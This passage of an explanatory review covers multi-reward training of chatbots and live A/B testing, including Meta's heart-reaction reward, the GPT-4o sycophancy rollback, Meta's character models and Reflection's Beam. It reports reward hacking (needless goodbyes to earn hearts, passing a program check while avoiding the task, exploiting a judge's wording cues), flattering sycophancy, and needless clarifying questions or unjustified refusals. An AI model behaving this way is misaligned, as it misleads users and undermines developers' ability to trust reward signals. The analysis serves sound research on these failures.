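Results for two attributes at a time were closer. With phi-1.5, MOPO scored 0.29 for helpfulness and 0.26 for harmlessness, PARM scored 0.28 and 0.24, and the weighted sum scored 0.21 and 0.20. The gap between MOPO and PARM is smaller than the usual variation between runs. On one of the two summarisation tests, PARM matched MOPO on preference and scored higher on faithfulness to the original post (0.49 to 0.45). The scores for PARM and the weighted sum are the best across the user weights tried, so a poor choice of weights did not put these baselines at a disadvantage.

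### Training for correctness and naturalness

In *One Model, Multiple Goals*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model at ByteDance on 30,000 examples from sales conversations. The model had to state facts correctly, such as a customer's credit limit or the interest on a loan, and also sound natural, two goals that conflict in commercial dialogue.

The first experiment added a reward for reasoning to a reward for response quality. Both scores ended lower than with training on each reward alone, as expected, since a model trained for two goals usually does worse on each than a model trained only for that goal. More importantly, training became less stable. The standard deviation rose from 0.02–0.04 to 0.07–0.08 for reasoning, and from 0.06–0.07 to 0.11–0.13 for response quality. Some individual cases improved under the mixed reward, so the two goals were not inherently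 incompatible.

Their method, MORE, separates the goals within each training step. The researchers first train the model on exercises with checkable answers, such as filling in a missing credit limit or calculating interest. They then freeze a copy of the model and use it as the reference for the KL penalty while they train the model's replies with the other rewards. The penalty discourages the model from losing the reasoning it has just been trained on.

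The method also reweights the rewards used in this second stage. For each sample, it ranks them by how strongly they would change the model's parameters. With five rewards, the strongest gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. This could be risky in a companion chatbot if an easily exploited preference score also produced the largest changes.

The next table shows what happened when Li and colleagues removed parts of the method.

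| Version | Naturalness | Reasoning | Fidelity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.65 | 1.55 | 1.28 | 1.57 |
| Both stages merged | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.56 |
| No reasoning exercises | 1.43 | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| No adaptive weights | 0.97 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.48 |

Merging the reasoning exercises into the main training raised reasoning from 1.27 to 1.39 but lowered naturalness from 1.43 to 1.22, compared with leaving the exercises out. Keeping the exercises in a separate stage raised both scores. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a training method can reduce a trade-off in dialogue. However, the scores came from DeepSeek-R1, a language model that also supplied the training rewards.

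In the study's human evaluation, professional annotators rated 241 replies from each of several models as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.66. MORE came first on all five attributes, ahead of ordinary fine-tuning, of a method that trains on a single set of preferences, and of another method with several rewards. This result supports the use of several scores, but the human comparison did not include a model trained on the plain sum of rewards, so the evidence that mixing rewards does harm rests on automated scores.

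On a second dataset, from customer service, a method with several fixed rewards did little better than standard preference training. It scored 1.27 for reasoning and 1.36 for coverage, while standard preference training scored 1.28 and 1.35. Its responses were somewhat more natural.

Li and colleagues also tested MORE on live traffic for 14 days. In sales, it increased conversions by 16.5% relative to the existing system, which followed a script. In customer service, user satisfaction rose by 1.1% relative to a system that retrieved stored answers. Neither test can separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of switching to a language model.

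### Separate policies

Another way to avoid conflict between rewards is to train a separate policy for each. Liang and colleagues do this, then combine the policies' predictions while generating each reply. Their largest gains came on science questions, where one reward was for a correct answer and the other for the required format. They report that their method beat the best alternative by 17.8 points with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, 8.0 with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.6 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

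The first lead came mostly from formatting. On the harder of the two tests, 81% of the DeepSeek model's answers had the right format, compared with 28% for the best alternative, but only 33% were correct, compared with 31%. The second lead appears to be inflated by an arithmetic error. One of the published averages does not match the three percentages it summarises, and recalculating it reduces the lead from 8.0 points to about 2.6.

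The trade-off also remained in the 3-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model answered 33.9% of the harder questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 31.9% with Liang and colleagues' method and to between 28.8% and 29.9% with the others. Formatting improved greatly with every method.

An experiment with models that call software tools gives more direct evidence on trade-offs. The researchers first trained models for correctness alone, then added a reward for format, and then one for length. When they used *GDPO* or multiplied the rewards together, correctness fell as they added rewards. With a weighted sum, correctness held fairly steady, but the model learned format and length less well. Separate policies kept correctness nearly constant and did better on format and length.

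The final differences in tool calling were small. Separate policies reached 53.5% overall accuracy, compared with 52.1% for *GDPO*, and *GDPO* was slightly ahead on a second measure of accuracy. The method's overall accuracy fell to 52.8% without the policy trained to fail and to 52.6% when all the rewards shared one policy, so both parts of the method seem to help a little.

Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, tested a compromise between mixing rewards and merging models. They trained a separate copy of a model on each reward, averaged the copies' parameters at intervals, and restarted every copy from the average. In their analysis, averaging after every step amounts to training on a weighted sum of the rewards, while averaging only at the end is ordinary model merging.

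In one experiment, researchers used three reward models to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts. The evaluation averaged the three reward models' scores with a measure of word overlap. Training on a mixed reward scored 0.453, merging once at the end scored 0.473, and merging every 40 steps in a 160-step run scored 0.485.

Gupta and colleagues had found that merged models balanced helpfulness and harmlessness less well than a model trained on both. The results may differ because all three rewards here measured how good a summary was, which made the copies less likely to diverge. Ghari and colleagues' theory also predicts better results when the best policies for the separate rewards are similar. But the merged models had an extra advantage because the researchers tried seven sets of merging weights, kept the model that the three reward models scored highest, and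 then evaluated it with the same reward models.

### When the reward model is also the judge

Testing a policy with the reward models that trained it can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose method A raises a reward score by 1.0, of which 0.8 is real improvement, while method B raises it by 1.4, of which 0.6 is real. B gets the higher score, although A's replies are better. Such tests favour the method that optimises the scores harder, which new methods are usually designed to do.

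The comparison between one score and several has a further bias. A model trained for helpfulness, humour and harmlessness will almost certainly do better on those three scores, taken together, than a model trained on only one of them. People's overall preference is a harder test for the model trained on several scores, because a single preference score is trained to predict it. Wu and colleagues ran this test and found a lead for several scores that may be due to chance. Williams found a large lead, but used labels from a language model.

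A different automated judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Li and colleagues report a fairly high correlation, 0.77, between DeepSeek-R1's ratings and people's. But that agreement may not hold for the unusual replies that training makes common, so people would need to rate replies from several stages of training.

None of these experiments had people compare constraints with a weighted sum. Moskovitz and colleagues relied on overlap and diversity scores, and Agnihotri and colleagues relied on reward models.

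Human tests of this kind need to be larger than most of those above. If the true lead were six percentage points, with 45% ties, as in Wu and colleagues' comparison of 200 pairs of answers, a study would need about 1,200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

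## Results from production chatbots

A company with a popular chatbot can run much larger tests than these. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns users to different versions of a model and compares how the users behave. Meta and OpenAI have published accounts of chatbots that they trained partly on user signals and tested in this way. Reflection has described Beam's rewards in detail, though it tested Beam with an automated judge and paid raters instead of live users. All these systems used several rewards, so their results are more useful for deciding how to weight and combine scores than for deciding whether to separate them.

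### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of Meta AI, a general assistant, can react to a reply with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to earn more of these reactions. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. An increase of 10 percentage points in a user's rate of giving hearts went with 8% higher odds of remaining active, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who already like the chatbot may be more inclined both to give hearts and to return.

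Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. Han and colleagues therefore built a dataset of a million replies, 10% of them with hearts, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which replies had one. The model's input was the reply and up to ten turns of the conversation. The higher share of hearts inflates the predicted probabilities, but training the dialogue model only required identifying which of several replies was most likely to receive a heart.

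On 5,000 later conversations, the classifier ranked a random reply with a heart above a random reply without one 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions during live tests. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to raise the score, so the correlation was weak evidence that the score would still predict heart reactions for a model that had learned to exploit it.

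The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with three reward models. One predicted which replies annotators would find more helpful, one detected unsafe replies and one predicted hearts. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. For each prompt, the policy generated four replies, and the researchers trained it on the one a reward model scored highest, with a KL penalty.

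The policy learned from all three reward models, but each had its own set of prompts, so no single reply had to satisfy all three. A reply to a heart prompt, for example, could earn a high reward for its predicted hearts without also scoring well for helpfulness.

Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. The table shows the change in heart reactions in this live test, along with other measurements of the three versions.

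| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies to test prompts (%) | Replies containing "bye" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7 | 2.8 |

This is roughly 1,000 hearts per million prompts for the first version, 1,097 for the second and 1,280 for the third. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 19% for the smaller gain and 19% to 37% for the larger. These intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one person may send many, so the true intervals are probably wider. The larger gain is convincing, but the smaller one could be due to chance.

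Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the second version and 16% in the third. These percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley–Terry score has no fixed zero. The differences in points, 0.07 and 0.25, are more informative. If they held for a typical pair of replies, annotators would prefer the version trained without hearts to the second version about 52% of the time and to the third about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss, though the estimate comes from the same reward model used to train the policies.

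The goodbyes arose because users often give a heart as they leave, to end a conversation warmly. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The classifier learned to associate farewells with hearts, but it had no way to learn that farewells get hearts mainly when the user is content and ready to go, so it also rewarded farewells at other times.

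Some replies made no sense as conversation. One user greeted the chatbot, which replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Another user typed gibberish and received a goodbye turn after turn. A sensibleness score would probably have caught the farewell given in reply to a greeting, since it was out of context. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which tend to keep a conversation open.

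However, goodbyes can account for only a small part of the gain in hearts. If replies with "bye" kept earning hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%. Most of the 28% gain probably came from a more cheerful tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and average reply length hardly changed.

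A heart score therefore measures one narrow kind of preference. Han and colleagues found that their classifier was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and considered it useful mainly for tone. It also gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, which users seldom like. Filtering unsafe conversations out of its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias against refusals.

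For future work, they suggest replacing a weighted sum with a gate that rewards predicted hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. They expect the helpfulness model to score a goodbye highly when the user is leaving and poorly when there is no reason for it. They did not test the idea, and it would require both models to score the same replies. A single threshold would also work poorly because Bradley–Terry scores are not comparable across messages. Comparing each reply's score with that of the original model's reply to the same message would avoid this problem.

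### An extra thumbs signal in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, changed the system prompt that Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

This system already had several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written principles and whether users like a reply among the things the company considers when choosing rewards. The update added another reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its other changes included fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together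 they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been restraining sycophancy.

A reward can lose influence in this way even if its weight stays the same. Suppose a candid reply leads a flattering one by 0.4 points on the primary reward, and two changes to training each give the flattering reply an extra 0.25 points. With either change alone, the candid reply still wins by 0.15, so a developer who tested the changes one at a time would approve both. With both changes, the candid reply loses by 0.1.

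OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". It published no weights and no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that reward contributed. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) does give the weights for OlaMind, a customer-service model. Dialogue quality, policy compliance and tool use each have a weight of 1, and correct formatting has a weight of 0.2. Readers can therefore tell that good formatting could not make up for a serious failure elsewhere.

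Other accounts of the update are broadly consistent with OpenAI's. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and described thumbs ratings as a signal that OpenAI already used in training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI, in an internal review, blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. All these accounts ultimately depend on the company's own analysis.

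The tests before release are better documented. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the people who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies to those of other candidates and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was off. But OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the measurements over its testers' impressions.

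Restoring the previous version did not fully solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and these included the restored version. A live test compares a new model with the current one, so it will not detect a fault that both share.

OpenAI later added a sycophancy score to the rewards used to train GPT-5, rating replies in conversations that resembled real use. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early live tests of the fast model, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

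These results are encouraging evidence for giving a known fault its own score, but they don't come from a controlled test. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 on the same kind of rating it used to measure the improvement. The live result is more persuasive than the one on fixed messages because it came from a random sample of replies to real users.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users disliked the change, finding GPT-5 colder and feeling as if they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A sycophancy score can increase the penalty for flattery, but the company still has to decide how much warmth and usage to give up to reduce it.

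### Human preferences first, user signals second

Meta took a more cautious approach with the AI characters that users create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, developed from early 2024 to spring 2025. The main reward came from a Bradley–Terry model trained on annotators' comparisons of how engaging replies were. Models that predicted user signals had only a supporting role, because the researchers found those signals noisy even after heavy filtering.

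Meta's goal was engagement, which it measured in two ways during week-long A/B tests. *Breadth* is the share of periods in the week when a user was active, averaged over all users. *Depth* is the total activity divided by the number of users who were active at all.

Depth can fall even if nobody uses the chatbot less. Suppose 50 people send 10 messages each, so depth is 10 messages per person. If a new version attracts 10 more people who send 2 messages each, total activity rises from 500 to 520 messages, but depth falls to 8.7. A developer therefore needs to look at both measures.

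In version 12, training optimized the reward too far. The win rate in the next table is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's. "User traffic" means conversations with the public, and "internal traffic" means conversations with annotators and staff. The last two columns show the change in engagement in live tests.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic (%) | Win rate, internal traffic (%) | Breadth (%) | Depth (%) |
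|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7 | 65.8 | +2.1 | +3.8 |
| 11 | 66.5 | 63.7 | +4.5 | +18.2 |
| 12 | 70.7 | 43.7 | +0.1 | −2.9 |
| 13 | 58.8 | 57.3 | +2.1 | +19.4 |
| 14 | 68.1 | 57.3 | +8.8 | +11.2 |
| 15 | 55.7 | 50.3 | +0.4 | +5.0 |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic but was the only one of these versions to reduce depth, by 2.9% with a margin of error of 2.7 points. The reduction was probably real but may have been very small. Breadth barely changed, which makes an influx of casual users an unlikely explanation. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had moved into a region where the reward model's scores were unreliable.

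They then set a ceiling of 65% for the win rate, with 60% as the ideal. Their own figures give this rule limited support, because versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on user traffic and produced some of the largest gains in engagement. The gap between the two win rates is a more promising warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. But a rule based on either measure would be drawn from one failure and needs more testing.

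A second reward model provided little check on the one used for training. It compared the two replies directly instead of scoring each separately, but still preferred version 12's replies on user traffic 66.8% of the time. Both reward models started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and learned from the same preference data, which may be why they made similar mistakes.

The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices with 72.5% accuracy on that month's batch, but only 55.8% on November's. A model also trained on the November data reached 72.5% on that batch. When Meta trained the same model on prompts from conversations with its latest version instead of older prompts, depth was 10.6% higher and breadth 1.6% higher.

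Nie and colleagues tried to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. Continuing and thumbs-up were the most reliable. In a small study, scores for these two closely matched the preference model's ranking of versions, and rose from version 7 to version 12. This agreement is a limited test of reliability, however, because the preference model overrated version 12.

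Even these two signals had biases that made them unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a useful question, then gave one to the final answer. A model trained on these ratings would learn to give long answers instead of asking what the user meant. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. Meta AI learned to say goodbye because of much the same bias.

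The other two biases came from the circumstances of a conversation. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a classifier could predict reactions partly by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply. It could also rely on how happy the user had seemed before the reply. These circumstances are the same for all candidate replies to a given message, so a classifier that has learned to rely on them may be poor at identifying the better reply.

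For these reasons, and because of version 12's failure, Meta kept user signals out of reinforcement learning. It used them as extra scores when choosing among several replies, then trained the model to imitate the chosen ones. This gives the model less opportunity to exploit a signal, because it can learn only from replies that an existing model has written.

Fixing a flaw in the reward did not always remove the unwanted behavior from the policy. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not earn reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The researchers concluded that developers have to check the training prompts as well as the reward.

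Engagement is also a poor measure of the model's other abilities. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics and 66.6% on a programming test, while the Llama model that Meta had started from scored 68.0% and 86.0%. But the share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, as judged by a language model. Annotators had been marking these violations and rewriting replies to remove them, so this improvement followed from labels for that specific fault.

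### Penalties and gates in Beam

To train Beam on open-ended conversation, its developers used a language model as a judge with written criteria instead of predicting what users would do. The judge compared each of Beam's replies with a fixed reply from another model. Based on the nine attributes that human annotators had rated, it gave one verdict on a five-level scale, which Reflection converted to a number from 0 to 1.

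The nine attributes therefore guided a single preference score rather than serving as nine separate rewards. This is consistent with the finding that one factor accounted for most of the variation in the human ratings. Reflection added separate scores only for faults that the preference score handled badly.

One of these faults, asking unnecessary questions, came from another part of Beam's training. Some tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information before it could use software tools, and it then began asking questions in ordinary conversations that didn't need them. Reflection added two graders. One checked for unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions and self-praise. The other checked for withheld content, such as refusing without good reason or asking for clarification instead of answering.

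The reward for these conversations had roughly this form:

reward = preference × padding factor × withholding factor − length penalty

A factor of 1 leaves the preference score unchanged, and a lower factor reduces it. In a made-up example, the judge gives a padded reply a preference score of 0.75, the padding factor is 0.6 and the length penalty is 0.05. The reward is 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.05, or 0.40. A plainer reply with a preference score of 0.5, no faults and a length penalty of 0.02 gets a higher reward of 0.48.

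Reflection based the size of each penalty on how often human labels agreed with the grader when it reported a fault. This is sensible because if half of a grader's warnings are wrong, a heavy penalty would punish as many good replies as bad ones. According to Reflection, the two graders reduced unnecessary questions and requests for clarification.

The padding and withholding penalties also cover opposite errors. A model penalised only for asking questions might learn to guess what the user wants, and a model penalised only for withholding an answer might bury the answer in extra material. Meta AI's heart score cut follow-up questions by half, while Beam asked too many. The best number of questions varies, so a score that only counted them would be a poor measure of quality.

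Rewards were stricter for instructions with a checkable condition, such as a word limit. A reply earned 1 point if a program confirmed that it met the condition and a judge confirmed that it answered the request, and 0 otherwise. Without the judge, the policy learned to pass the program's check while avoiding the task.

Other requests had about 22 written requirements on average, and again a reply earned a point only if it met every one. Reflection found that this produced more replies that met every requirement than averaging the requirements or giving partial credit did. A model that meets each of 22 requirements 95% of the time averages 95%, but if the failures are independent, it meets all of them in only 32% of replies. At 80% per requirement, it would meet them all in fewer than 1% of replies and rarely earn a point, so all-or-nothing rewards need a model that is already fairly good.

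Reflection also simplified Beam's reward for factual questions during development. The first version had five levels that distinguished confident answers from hedged ones, but the judge inferred confidence from wording, and the policy learned to exploit this. Each extra distinction in a score gives the policy another way to exploit the judge. The final version gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for admitting ignorance and 0 for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right.

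Reflection needed three attempts to make training on conversation work. In the first, scores peaked and then collapsed. For the second, it used a stronger judge and better comparison replies, and scores plateaued. For the third, it fixed the exploits it had found, and scores rose throughout training. Several things changed between attempts, so it is unclear from these runs whether the graders, the judge or the comparison replies made the most difference.

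The final version of Beam scored 1,044 on an Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into ratings, with another open-weight model, GLM 5.2, fixed at 1,000. The automated test predicted that Beam would beat GLM 5.2 in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%. This agreement is the strongest evidence that the gains were real, because the automated judge used the same nine attributes as the reward and its results alone would be weaker evidence. The conversation prompts in this part of training contained only the user's first message, so the preference reward could not teach Beam to remain coherent over a long exchange, although separate tasks tested whether it remembered instructions.

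Reflection also tried to predict which habits training would strengthen. If p is the share of replies that show a habit, and g is how far the reward for those replies exceeds the reward for others, measured in standard deviations, then

rate of change in the log-odds of the habit ∝ g × p × (1 − p)

For a given g, a habit found in 20% of replies changes about 16 times as fast on this scale as one found in 1%. A rare habit that earns higher reward will therefore spread slowly at first, then speed up. A developer can estimate p and g before training. Reflection used such estimates to find rewards that would encourage formulaic structure or needless formatting, then changed the filters and rewards to discourage them.

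A related formula predicted overall gains well across 318 training runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual improvements in each reward. But Reflection measured only a few dozen groups of replies at the start of a run, which may be too few to measure rare habits. If 0.72% of replies contained a goodbye, as in Meta AI before heart training, a sample of 300 replies would include about two goodbyes.

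### What live tests measure

A/B tests are good at showing how a change of model affects user behaviour. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, and a test with a million prompts can detect a difference of a few hundred hearts. But the quality of replies is only one of many causes of users' behaviour. For example, Meta measured a 1.7% rise in breadth over text-only versions when it let its characters make pictures on request.

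The same behaviour can also mean different things. People may send more messages because they are enjoying themselves or because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them, and someone who gets a clear answer may leave immediately. User signals can even conflict. Goodbyes may earn hearts but end conversations early, so a company that counted hearts could choose a different model from one that counted messages.

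Measuring behaviour over a longer period does not necessarily solve this problem, since people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Yet the sycophantic version had already done better at bringing users back each day, a measure closer to long-term use than a thumbs-up is.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest ChatGPT users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since people who are already lonely or distressed may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a company that measured satisfaction by hours of use would count these people as its most satisfied users.

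Averages can hide serious effects on a few people. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. Even if a new model affected all 70 badly, their behaviour would hardly change the average. OpenAI would have to search specifically for conversations that show these signs.

Most users leave no reaction. With hearts on only 0.1% of replies, a live test provides almost no information about what people thought of the other 99.9%, and users who react may want different things from those who don't. Hearts on Meta AI were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. A model could therefore get worse at tasks such as explaining a tax form without losing many hearts.

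Developers can address several of these gaps by scoring a random sample of replies from each version in the live test, as OpenAI did for sycophancy in GPT-5. The sample includes replies that nobody reacted to, and raters or a judge can assess sensibleness, accuracy or any other attribute directly. The sample need not be large for common faults. In Meta's heart study, 1,000 replies from each version would have contained about 7 goodbyes without the heart reward and 28 at its highest weight, a difference that would have been easy to see if someone had thought to count goodbyes.
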